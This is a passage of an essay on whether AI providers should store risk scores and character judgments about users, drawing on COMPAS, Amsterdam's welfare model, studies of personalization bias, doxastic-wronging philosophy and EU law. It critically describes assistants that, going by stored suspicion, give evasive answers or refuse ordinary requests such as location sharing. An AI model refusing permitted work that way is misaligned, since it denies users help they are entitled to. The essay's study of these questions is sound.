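Calibration isn't enough for fairness either. Suppose half the users in some group each have a 10% chance of misusing a tool and the other half each have a 30% chance. A provider that makes no effort to tell them apart could give everyone in the group a score of 20%. The score would be perfectly calibrated, but the safer half would have scores twice as high as their actual risk.

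Philosophers are still looking for fairness conditions that are easier to satisfy together. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition related to calibration that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. For now, a provider has to choose which kind of equality it wants and give reasons. A reasonable choice depends on the penalty. If a flag only sends a session to a reviewer, equal precision makes sense, because the reviewer needs to know how likely a flag is to be correct. If people lose their accounts when flagged, the false-positive rate deserves more weight, because it measures how often innocent users are flagged.

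### Arrests are not crimes

All sides in the COMPAS dispute compared the scores with arrests, because nobody has a complete list of who committed crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants counted as false positives had probably reoffended without getting caught.

This affects fairness if the police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups commit a crime within two years, and the police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 30% in the other. The arrest rates are then 18% and 9%. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as twice as dangerous, although both groups offend at the same rate. It would also satisfy all three conditions in the theorem, so no audit that relied on arrest records could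 detect the problem.

Researchers call this label bias because the error is in the labels, the "correct answers" that a tool learns from. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap in a tool that Facebook used to decide when to send someone to check on a user. The company wanted to predict suicide risk, but the tool predicted whether somebody had assessed the user as high-risk. Such a tool learns to imitate the assessors, including their mistakes.

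AI providers have the same difficulty. A provider can see that a monitor flagged a chat or that a reviewer banned an account, but a flag is not the same as harm, and the provider seldom learns what the user did next. Suppose its reviewers treat a request as more serious when it is full of slang than when it is in polite standard English. Users who write in slang will get more flags, and a model trained on those flags will learn to associate slang with abuse. Models' stereotype-based guesses, which MirageBench counted, could enter the records in the same way.

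This affects an event record less than a label. The entry "Asked how to read a former partner's messages" is true whether the reviewer was harsh or lenient. But reviewers decide which events to keep, so the records of two users who behaved identically could still differ in length.

### How well anyone can predict

The unequal errors matter more because there are many of them. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid tested whether COMPAS was more accurate than untrained people. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

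Even 65% accuracy is little better than predicting that no one will be arrested again, which would be right about 64% of the time on the corrected figures for Broward County.

Dressel and Farid's other result is more relevant to AI providers. A simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS did with all its questions, so the questions about friends, family and personality seem to have added almost nothing. Chat logs may contain more information than a questionnaire, but before paying for a personality profile, a provider should compare it with a similarly simple formula.

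*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with much the same result, but found that algorithms did better than people in other settings. Newer tools are somewhat better than COMPAS. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* lists machine-learning studies of general recidivism with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.82. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend, so guessing would score 0.5. A tool with an AUC of 0.75 still ranks one such pair in four the wrong way round.

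Wang and colleagues think such limits are part of a bigger problem. They use "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They studied eight systems, including COMPAS, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each. These include label bias, unequal errors, weak predictions, and data that rarely come from the place where people use the tool. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial release decisions, used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was more than ten times rarer than in those data, so the tool's thresholds kept too many people in jail. A monitor tuned on one country's users, or on programmers, could misjudge other users for the same reason.

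The decision can also affect the outcome. When a court sets high bail because a defendant seems risky, the bail can make reoffending more likely. Similarly, a wrongly restricted user who opens a second account to get some work done has broken a rule because of the restriction.

Wang and colleagues conclude that systems of this kind are illegitimate until their developers show how they avoid the flaws. But the alternative is usually human judgment, and Chouldechova points to a large body of research in which data-driven tools were more accurate than professionals. That's a good reason not to ban prediction outright. Putting the burden of proof on the developer still seems right for AI accounts, though, because the provider has all the data and the user usually doesn't know that a score exists.

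This definition would cover a risk estimate on an account, and it would exclude the label "dishonest" only because that label predicts nothing specific enough to check.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Amsterdam's officials knew about most of these problems, and about the national scandal over childcare benefits, when they built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. They began designing it in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as the value of their assets and how many addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, consulted outside experts, and later gave journalists the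 code.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that examined the system, published results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
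| Wrong flags as a share of all flags on the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

People without Dutch nationality fared worse under the model on the first three measures, and Dutch nationals fared worse on the fourth. The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations, which can involve requests for bank statements, meetings and home visits.

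The percentages imply that staff had judged about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones to be worth investigating. With base rates so different, the four rows could not all have been equal between the two groups. The city also admitted that deciding what was "worth investigating" involved subjective judgment, so some of the difference in base rates could be label bias.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Applications that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For applications that hadn't deserved it, the city did the opposite. On the old data, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the two groups differed more than before in the share of their flags that were wrong, and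 the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the correction hadn't targeted.

According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, enforcement staff would check the model's choices during a pilot. Smart Check screened every new application between June and August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also mostly increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city shelved the project in November.

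More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was far too low for real applications and led to the extra investigations. A higher threshold would have fixed that. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

When the city tested its own staff, it found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others, so the algorithm's result doesn't show that caseworkers are fairer. The city's Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, raised an objection that fairer error rates wouldn't have answered. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everybody was disproportionate.

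Amsterdam knew its applicants' nationality and gender, and it had investigators who could find out whether an application was wrong. AI providers usually have neither advantage. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A correction that works on last year's data may be wrong this year, so somebody has to keep measuring.

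### How assistants treat different users

An assistant can also treat groups unequally without any risk score, because its memory may include a user's job, income, religion or family. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested this by giving 15 language models a psychological test of how well people understand emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels, which is joy. Kevin isn't the user, so what the model remembers about the user shouldn't affect its answer.

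The researchers wrote each user profile in two versions. The advantaged user had money, useful connections and opportunities, while the disadvantaged one faced barriers in the same parts of life. They also dropped nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on someone's background. These are the scores of four of the models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
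| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Seven of the 15 models showed a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of user. Six of them, including the strongest models in the test, did better for the advantaged user, by one to five percentage points. The seventh, Qwen2.5 7B, did better for the disadvantaged user, by almost seven points.

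Adding any profile lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by more than ten points, even for the advantaged user, and the choice of profile made less difference. Models often use memories that they should ignore, as PersistBench also found. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports an accuracy gap of 40% to 90% between mainstream models and people in judging when a remembered preference should affect an answer. Keeping irrelevant facts out of the prompt would therefore help disadvantaged users more than trying to make the model react equally to everyone's facts.

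Fang and colleagues also tested advice, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended worse ways of handling a difficult emotion to women and non-binary users than to men. A small Qwen model did the opposite. The direction of the bias differs between models, so a provider can't assume that a new version has the same bias as the old one. Training can reduce the gap, but it can overshoot, as in Amsterdam. After training on 500 examples, the small model Gemma-2-2B went from favouring advantaged users by 5.5 points to favouring disadvantaged ones by 2.3.

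Misjudging how Kevin feels is very different from suspecting the user of lying, and there is less evidence about suspicion. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, a stated identity made Claude Sonnet 5 less suspicious, but the identity was that of one well-known Anthropic employee, not a social group. Holmov and colleagues found that inferred gender had no real effect on how often small open models refused requests.

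Claude Sonnet 5 is the only one of these models that resembles what people use at the end of 2026. All 15 models in *The Personalization Trap* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have smaller gaps or different ones.

Dialect and education could be harder to deal with than a stored profile, because a user can delete a memory about a job but can't easily change how they write. Holmov and colleagues' models barely distinguished a hostile manner from malicious intent. If a model mistakes a blunt dialect, or the short sentences of someone still learning English, for hostility, it could treat those users as suspects in every conversation.

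A provider could test for this easily. It could take a few hundred borderline requests and event records, rewrite them in different dialects or attach different profiles, and count how often the model refuses or adds a suspicious note. Robin's question about the router should get the same answer whether Robin is a surgeon or a cleaner. The test requires no personal data about real users, and the provider could repeat it with every new model.

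But a model could pass that test and still falsely flag people in some groups more often, because of the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute. To measure those errors, the provider would need to know which groups its users belong to and which of the flagged people were innocent. It would have to ask people for their ethnicity or religion to check its recorded suspicions about them, and many would reasonably refuse.

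## Whether a judgment can wrong the person judged

If a provider overcame all these difficulties, its judgment of Robin would be true and well supported, and the provider would be no more likely to misjudge Robin than to misjudge anyone else. Premise 5 is that keeping such a judgment does not wrong the user. This seems hard to deny, since nobody is entitled to other people's good opinion. But some philosophers think a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if it is true and the believer never acts on it.

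### The guest taken for a waiter

Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* describes a philosopher at a restaurant dinner after a conference. As the philosopher returns to the table, another diner, Jim, mistakes the philosopher for a waiter and asks why his water hasn't come. Jim's guess was reasonable, because the philosopher has dark skin, like most of the waiters and unlike most of the diners. The philosopher laughs off the mistake but lies awake over it.

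Basu thinks Jim wronged the philosopher by what he believed as well as by what he said. Philosophers call this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) define it by three features. The wrong is done to a particular person, who could expect an apology. It lies in the belief itself, not in anything the believer did before or afterwards, and it comes from the content of the belief, not merely from its effects.

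Put together from these papers, the argument is roughly this:

1. People resent some beliefs about themselves and want apologies for them. In Basu and Schroeder's example, someone who has been sober for eight months comes home with a colleague's wine on their sleeve, and can see that their spouse thinks they have been drinking.
2. Resentment is often good evidence that somebody has failed to meet a moral demand.
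3. An apology for acts alone isn't enough. The spouse could apologise for the look, or for not asking first, and go on believing it.
4. A belief can wrong someone even if nothing follows from it. A security guard believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the handbag she is carrying, but he hates his employer and lets her go. Basu thinks he has still wronged her.
5. Truth and good evidence don't always remove the wrong. Sherlock Holmes insults nearly everyone he meets, though his deductions are usually correct.
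6. So a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if it is accurate and hidden.

Basu's explanation is that Holmes looks at people as "objects to be studied, predicted, and managed". People want others to relate to them as persons with their own understanding of who they are. Basu adds that being misjudged hurts more for members of groups that depend more on others for respect. If so, equal error rates wouldn't make the wrongs equal, because two users could be equally likely to be falsely labeled "dishonest" while one has more reason to resent it.

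In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu describes Spencer, a "supposedly rational racist", whose case is the closest to that of an accurate AI system. Spencer waits tables and expects the black diner in his section to tip badly, citing studies in which black diners tipped less on average than white ones. Basu grants that he bears no ill will and has read the studies correctly, but holds that he still wrongs the diner. Basu asks readers to assume that he does and then looks for the best explanation, so the case can't persuade anyone who doubts that Spencer's belief wrongs the diner.

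### Control, acts and evidence

One common objection is that people can't choose their beliefs. Someone watching the rain can't decide to believe it's dry. If beliefs simply happen to people, as tornadoes do, they can't wrong anybody.

Basu and Schroeder reply that people have more control over their beliefs than this suggests. Someone who doesn't care what Taylor Swift's dog is called can hear the name without forming a belief about it. People also apply tougher standards to conclusions they dislike, as tobacco companies did with research on lung cancer. The reply works less well for the spouse who smells wine, because that spouse cares a great deal.

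The objection hardly matters for an AI system, though. Software saves notes about users because somebody designed it to, and the provider can change the design or delete the notes.

Another objection is that the wrong lies in acts rather than beliefs. Basu illustrates it with two police officers, Stella and Stanley, who hear in a briefing that 92% of the black residents in their area have open arrest warrants. Each sees a black resident and believes the person has one. Stella stops the resident, but Stanley doesn't, because he knows that the police use warrants to raise money. Stanley seems to deserve praise, although he believes the same thing as Stella.

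Basu replies with two examples, the security guard and a racist hermit who finds a man's photograph in some rubbish and concludes that the man smells of curry. The hermit is right by luck and never meets the man. If the hermit wrongs him, then not all wrongs are acts. Many people, though, will feel that the hermit has a nasty mind but has wronged nobody.

The most detailed criticism concerns evidence. In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre accept that the examples are compelling. They ask what happens if the spouse smells the wine and goes from 10% to 80% confident that their partner is drinking again, without quite believing it. The partner would have much the same complaint, yet it would be strange to ask the spouse to stay at 10% after smelling wine.

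If only unjustified beliefs can wrong people, the theory can't explain the complaint about the 80%, because the evidence justifies that figure. If justified beliefs can wrong people too, a loyal friend may have to think, "The evidence shows that my friend behaved shamefully, but I don't believe it," which is close to incoherent. Enoch and Spectre conclude that something related to the belief wrongs the person, such as a failure to ask, a racist attitude or an act.

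That seems the better view. A duty to think well of people despite the evidence would also be easy to exploit. Basu mentions a woman who is cheating on her partner and acts hurt when the partner asks whom she has been texting. A user with a harmful plan could act hurt in the same way when an assistant questions the plan.

But Enoch and Spectre's point about confidence doesn't help the provider. If Robin has a legitimate complaint about the entry "dishonest", the provider can't answer it by changing the entry to "80% likely to be dishonest".

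### Moral encroachment

Basu and Schroeder answer the objection about evidence by arguing that whether evidence is adequate depends on what is at stake. The objection is that good evidence seems to be an adequate reason for a belief, just as a man who misses lunch with a friend because his father is dying has an adequate reason and owes no apology. Their position is moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs to be justified.

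The spouse would then need stronger evidence to conclude "drinking again" than "biting nails again". Ma and Valton apply the idea to software in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023). A medical program might need more tests, or more reliable ones, to conclude that a patient has a 75% chance of terminal cancer than to conclude that the patient has a 75% chance of flu.

Hirvelä distinguishes moderate encroachers, who think a belief's justification depends partly on the moral status of the actions it licenses, from radical ones, who think it depends partly on the moral status of the belief itself. *Moral encroachment and reasons of the wrong kind* objects to the radical view on the grounds that a belief can be morally bad without being more likely to be false. This is a serious problem because we normally demand more evidence to guard against error.

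Even if moral encroachment is true, it doesn't show that a well-supported judgment wrongs anyone. Basu (2021) treats encroachment and doxastic wronging as distinct ideas in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, and Enoch and Spectre point out that strong enough evidence can meet the higher standard that encroachment sets.

A provider doesn't need to settle this dispute to require more evidence for more damaging judgments. Recording a judgment is an act, and everybody agrees that people should act more carefully when the stakes are higher. Two curt messages might be enough to record "prefers blunt answers", but one request about a former partner's messages is nowhere near enough to record "controlling and dishonest".

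### Whether stored text is a belief

These points about belief may apply to AI even if a line of text in a database isn't a belief. According to Ma and Valton, something believes a claim if, roughly, it tends to reason and act as it sensibly would if the claim were true. By that standard, an unused sentence in a database isn't a belief. But once software loads the sentence into a prompt and the assistant treats the user more warily because of it, the whole system has something that works much like a belief.

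Ma and Valton would accept calling such a judgment a "belief-like state", but that doesn't settle whether it can wrong anyone. They discuss Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, whom COMPAS rated 8 out of 10 for risk. Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies, got a 3. One of them thinks Borden's score wronged her whether or not anyone saw or used it, and the other doesn't.

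Basu's explanation also fits software badly. Jim should have seen the philosopher as a colleague, but a database has no such relationship with anyone, so it can't fail in one as Jim did.

The argument can still be made in a different form. A company decided what its software would infer about Robin, where to store those inferences and who could read them. These decisions were acts by people who could have done otherwise, so the first two objections to doxastic wronging don't apply. Robin's complaint doesn't depend on the hermit case either. It needs only the premise that people should have a good reason to gather damaging conclusions about someone and keep them where they can affect how that person is treated.

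A label also lacks the accountable speaker that ordinary gossip has. If a neighbour says that Robin is dishonest, a listener can ask how the neighbour knows, and blame the neighbour if the answer is feeble. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that because nobody can hold a machine responsible, there are neglected limits on when its outputs give people a reason to believe something. A moderator who reads "dishonest" in Robin's file faces these limits unless a person has checked the entry and will answer for it.

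### The claim to be treated as an individual

Users might object more simply that they want to be judged on their own conduct, not on what similar people do. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on profiling by computer, gives the example of an employer who avoids hiring young women because some leave to raise children. A woman who never planned to leave could fairly ask not to be judged by her group.

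The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen criticised this claim in *We Are All Different* (2011). All predictions about people depend on generalisations. Even an employer who reads a reference relies on the general fact that people with good references tend to work well. Treating someone as an individual therefore can't mean ignoring statistics. He suggests it means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get.

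On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, a provider would treat Robin more as an individual by reading more of Robin's chats, which makes it awkward to object that stored profiles fail to treat people as individuals. Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, also finds that the idea can't support a complete theory of wrongful stereotyping, because it either misses some cases or fails to explain what is wrong with them.

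Still, it seems wrong to condemn a person on statistics alone. In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues them for the price of a ticket. The chance that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organiser should win.

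The problem remains even when the odds are higher. In another well-known example, 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while one hides, and nobody can tell from a distance which one hid. Any given prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but convicting one on that basis alone seems wrong. Many people would convict on the word of an eyewitness who was right less than 96% of the time.

Enoch, Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed an explanation in 2012. If the accused were innocent, an eyewitness would probably have said something different, but the ticket count would be the same. They add a practical reason. If courts punished people based on such figures, a spectator would gain little by buying a ticket, because one purchase barely changes the odds.

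The log of Robin's March request resembles the eyewitness's testimony, because the log would not contain the question if nobody had typed it. The judgment "controlling and dishonest" is much closer to the ticket count, because a model infers it from how people who write such things tend to behave. The model would probably write the same words even if Robin were the honest exception. Robin would also gain little from being honest, since honesty would hardly affect the entry.

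This doesn't rule out using statistics. The organiser could use the ticket count as a reason to check everybody's tickets, as Australia's welfare department once used income discrepancies to choose which files to open. The problem arises when someone treats the figure as a finding about one person.

### Blame and management

Basu's contrast between persons and objects comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who described two attitudes toward other people in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). In ordinary dealings, people argue with, resent, thank and forgive each other, which assumes that the other person can answer for what they do. People can also step back and treat someone as a problem to handle, as a nurse might with a delirious patient.

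In June, an assistant could remind Robin of the March request and ask whether the network scan has anything to do with the former partner. Robin could explain that the scan is to find a lost printer, take offence, or admit the connection. If the assistant instead gives a vaguer answer without mentioning its suspicion, it manages Robin as a risk and gives Robin no chance to reply.

Marušić and White's *How Can Beliefs Wrong* bases its account of doxastic wronging on a similar idea. People who reason together should be answerable to each other, and a belief can wrong someone by failing that standard. It is doubtful that a program can take part in such an exchange, but the company behind it can give reasons and hear appeals, which is what the developer with the unexplained "Cyber Abuse" warning wanted.

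Managing people isn't always disrespectful. Strawson thought anyone may step back in this way for a time, and Basu accepts that good friends often predict each other's actions. A user who has told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may be glad that it monitors for danger. Sometimes a provider also has to withhold an explanation because it would show an attacker how to avoid detection.

Calling Robin "dishonest" is a form of blame, and people who are blamed normally get a chance to respond. If the judgment is kept in a secret file, Robin gets no such chance, and the judgment is only useful for managing Robin. A risk estimate such as "4% chance" is a forecast, so even if it is wrong, it isn't an accusation against Robin.

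### Letting past conduct lapse

Even a true judgment of character can become false if a provider keeps it long enough. Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, argues that people sometimes owe it to each other to let go of old stories that no longer fit. Basu describes three ways of doing this, and each has a rough equivalent in software:

- Erasing leaves no trace. The provider deletes the March entry and any copies.
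- Archiving makes the memory hard to reach. The entry stays in a log that a reviewer can open during an appeal, but it never enters a prompt.
- Siloing keeps the memory away from other thoughts. The assistant sees the entry only when Robin asks about somebody else's device.

Information meant to stay in one setting can reach others. Basu notes that American juvenile courts originally destroyed young people's records so that they could start adult life afresh. Now agencies often share such records with schools and social services, and a family in public housing may lose its home as a result.

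Forgiveness is a weaker reason for a provider to forget than it first appears. Basu mentions a patient who remembers almost everything and so finds it harder to forgive. But if Robin did read the messages, it is up to the former partner, not the provider, to forgive Robin. The provider can only stop counting the request against Robin.

A better reason to avoid persistent judgments is that people need somewhere to think. People often try out an idea in a chat and then drop it. If every ugly question counted against them for years, they would ask fewer questions, including useful ones about abuse or their own bad impulses. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Reading the articles was no more dangerous than before, but readers had learned that someone might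 be watching.

The law already lets much worse conduct lapse. In England and Wales, a conviction becomes "spent" after a fixed period, and most employers and insurers must then ignore it:

| Adult's sentence | When the conviction becomes spent |
| --- | --- |
| Fine | 1 year after conviction |
| Prison, up to 1 year | 1 year after the sentence ends |
| Prison, over 1 and up to 4 years | 4 years after the sentence ends |
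| Prison, over 4 years, for most offences | 7 years after the sentence ends |

The periods are half as long for people who were under 18 when convicted, and a new conviction can extend them. It would be strange for an AI company to hold a question its AI refused to answer against Robin for longer than a court fine would count against them.

Research on reoffending supports limits of this kind. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, studied people first arrested in New York State in 1980. They calculated how long someone had to go without another arrest before their risk of one fell to that of the general population of the same age. For those first arrested at 18, it took 7.7 years for robbery, 4.3 for aggravated assault and 3.8 for burglary.

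After that, the old arrest is little guide to how a person's risk compares with that of an ordinary member of the public. But the general population includes other people with records, so the risk can still be a little higher than for someone who has never been arrested. These were also first arrests, and a long record would presumably stay relevant for longer. Nobody has published similar figures for requests to an AI assistant. A question is weaker evidence than an arrest, so it may well lose its relevance sooner, but that is a guess that providers could test.

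### What the former partner is owed

Robin's former partner and anyone Robin might date next also have a claim, because they never agreed to let the provider delete its record of the March request. If the provider deletes it and Robin then gets into someone's phone, that person could reasonably ask why Robin's fresh start mattered more than their safety.

Basu thinks stronger considerations can override the duty to forget, and the law makes similar exceptions. Employers can still see some spent convictions when they hire people to work with children, and some convictions that led to long sentences for serious violent or sexual offences never become spent. Under Clare's Law, police in England and Wales can tell someone that their partner has a history of violence.

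These claims are strongest for grave harms and repeated conduct. Stalking often consists of acts that look minor one at a time, so deleting the record of each act after a month could hide the pattern. That is a good reason to keep dated records of serious or repeated warning signs for longer, but little reason to keep a verdict on someone's character, because the former partner needs protection from particular acts.

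How long the record should last depends mostly on how long it helps protect anyone. Once Robin poses about the same risk as other people, the old entry gives a future partner almost no protection but still does Robin some harm.

### Robin a year later

The following March, Robin has a new partner. They often lose each other at festivals, and Robin asks the assistant how two people can share their locations.

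A quiet year is itself evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the first request there was a 30% chance that Robin was someone who would keep trying to spy on partners. Suppose that such people make another suspicious request in 20% of months, and everyone else in 1%. After 12 months without one, the chance is

0.3 × 0.8¹² / (0.3 × 0.8¹² + 0.7 × 0.99¹²) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. This assumes that Robin kept using the assistant and didn't simply take such questions elsewhere after the refusal, which would make the quiet year less reassuring.

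If the provider erased the March entry after six months, the assistant explains how both people can turn on location sharing. It should probably do the same if the provider archived or siloed the entry, because Robin is asking about an arrangement that both partners can see. If Robin asks how to do it without the new partner noticing, the assistant can refuse based on that request alone.

An assistant that had stored the judgment "controlling and dishonest" without a date might warn Robin about coercive control or decline to help, even though the new partner was waiting to accept the invitation.

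## Legal limits and narrower designs

If Robin lives in the European Union, two laws limit what a provider may conclude about Robin and how it may use that conclusion. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, including two that come close to judging character. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the information companies hold about them. Neither law mentions an assistant's opinion of its user, so applying them takes some interpretation.

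### The ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans AI systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The ban covers companies as well as governments.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* goes through the elements one by one. The guidelines date from February 2025 and aren't binding. As the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Applied to Robin, the elements look like this:

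| Element | The Commission's reading | A note that Robin is "controlling and dishonest" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system evaluates or classifies a person | The score can be a number, a ranking or a label | Met, since the note is a label |
| Over a certain period of time | A one-off rating from one specific context shouldn't count | Doubtful if the note rests on the March chat alone, but met if the system builds it up over months |
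| From behaviour or personal characteristics | Behaviour when using a service counts, and so does an inferred trait such as reliability | Met |
| The score leads to worse treatment | Extra inspections are enough, even if they do no harm, and the score needn't be the only cause | Met if the note makes answers more guarded |
| The treatment is in an unrelated context or disproportionate | Depends on the case | Open to argument |

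A provider would dispute the last element. The Commission exempts online platforms that profile users for safety, provided that the data are relevant to that purpose and the treatment isn't out of proportion to the misbehaviour. The June request fits this exemption fairly well, since the March request is relevant to it and the assistant responds only with a question or a slightly more general answer.

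The letter to the landlord in August is much harder to defend. The Commission asks what people would reasonably expect and whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose, and hardly anyone would expect a question about an ex to affect help with a deposit. The provider could say that the context is the same because Robin typed both requests into the same app, but people use a general assistant for things as different as their work, their health and their love lives.

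According to a recital in the Council of the EU's official text of the Act, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose. Checking for payment fraud is a specific purpose, but a general character note is hard to justify this way because its main appeal is that it might be useful for anything.

In one of the Commission's examples of a banned system, a city scores residents' trustworthiness from things like late library books, then cuts the benefits of people with low scores. In another, plainly based on the Dutch childcare scandal, a tax authority puts parents into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". Favourable labels can also break the rule when rewarding some people means treating others worse. But an online shop may offer easier refunds to customers who rarely return things, as long as everyone else keeps the normal service. A "trustworthy"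 label that spared some users a few questions would probably be acceptable for the same reason.

If an authority investigates, the provider has to show that its scoring is legitimate, which includes explaining what data it uses. So far this is mostly theoretical. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. Around February 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under it or the article's other bans. The EU amended the Act this summer. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two more prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026.

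### The ban on predicting crime from personality

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when verifiable facts already link the person to it. The reason given in the recital is that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour".

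This ban is more likely to apply to Robin's risk estimate than to the character note. The estimate, "4% chance of getting into another person's device or account without permission within a year", predicts a crime in any country where that is an offence. The note's "controlling and dishonest" doesn't, because being dishonest isn't a crime. Replacing vague labels with precise estimates would therefore make a provider more likely to breach this ban, though less likely to breach the one on social scoring.

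It would have two defences. The first rests on the word "solely" in the ban. The Commission accepts that an assessment can fall outside the ban if it also uses other evidence that is real, substantial and meaningful. The second is that anybody can verify the March request, because it is in the log, though a lawyer could object that asking a question doesn't link Robin to a crime. An estimate based only on Robin's age, recent break-up and writing style would have neither defence.

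Second, the ban mostly doesn't apply to private companies. The Commission would apply it to a company that carries out law enforcement tasks, acts at the request of the police, or has a legal duty to look for particular crimes, as banks do with money laundering. A company that profiles customers for its ordinary business and safety, without aiming to predict a specific offence, isn't covered. An AI provider's monitoring probably counts as ordinary safety work. That argument would be weaker if the provider set out to predict a specific offence, and weaker still if the police had asked for the list.

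Referrals like those OpenAI and Anthropic now make are easier to justify because staff read an actual threat and decide whether it is credible, rather than relying on a profile.

### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR covers opinions about people as well as facts. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. An AI system's note about a user's honesty would be the user's personal data too.

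Several of the regulation's principles therefore apply to it. A company must collect personal data for a specified purpose, limit the data to what that purpose requires, keep them accurate, and keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Robin also has a right to see the data, have mistakes corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased.

The right of access can work well. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memories because 80 people used this right to get copies of their data and donated the copies.

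Correction is harder when the entry is a judgment. In *Nowak* the court said that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments failed to record what the examiner really thought. By that standard, Robin could correct an event record that misquotes the March question. If Robin's housemate typed the question and the log can't show this, Robin could ask the provider to add a statement saying so, since the GDPR lets people complete incomplete records. But it isn't clear what would make "dishonest" legally inaccurate if the system did infer it from Robin's chats, so Robin's better argument is that the provider never needed the note.

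### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human involved, give their side and contest the decision.

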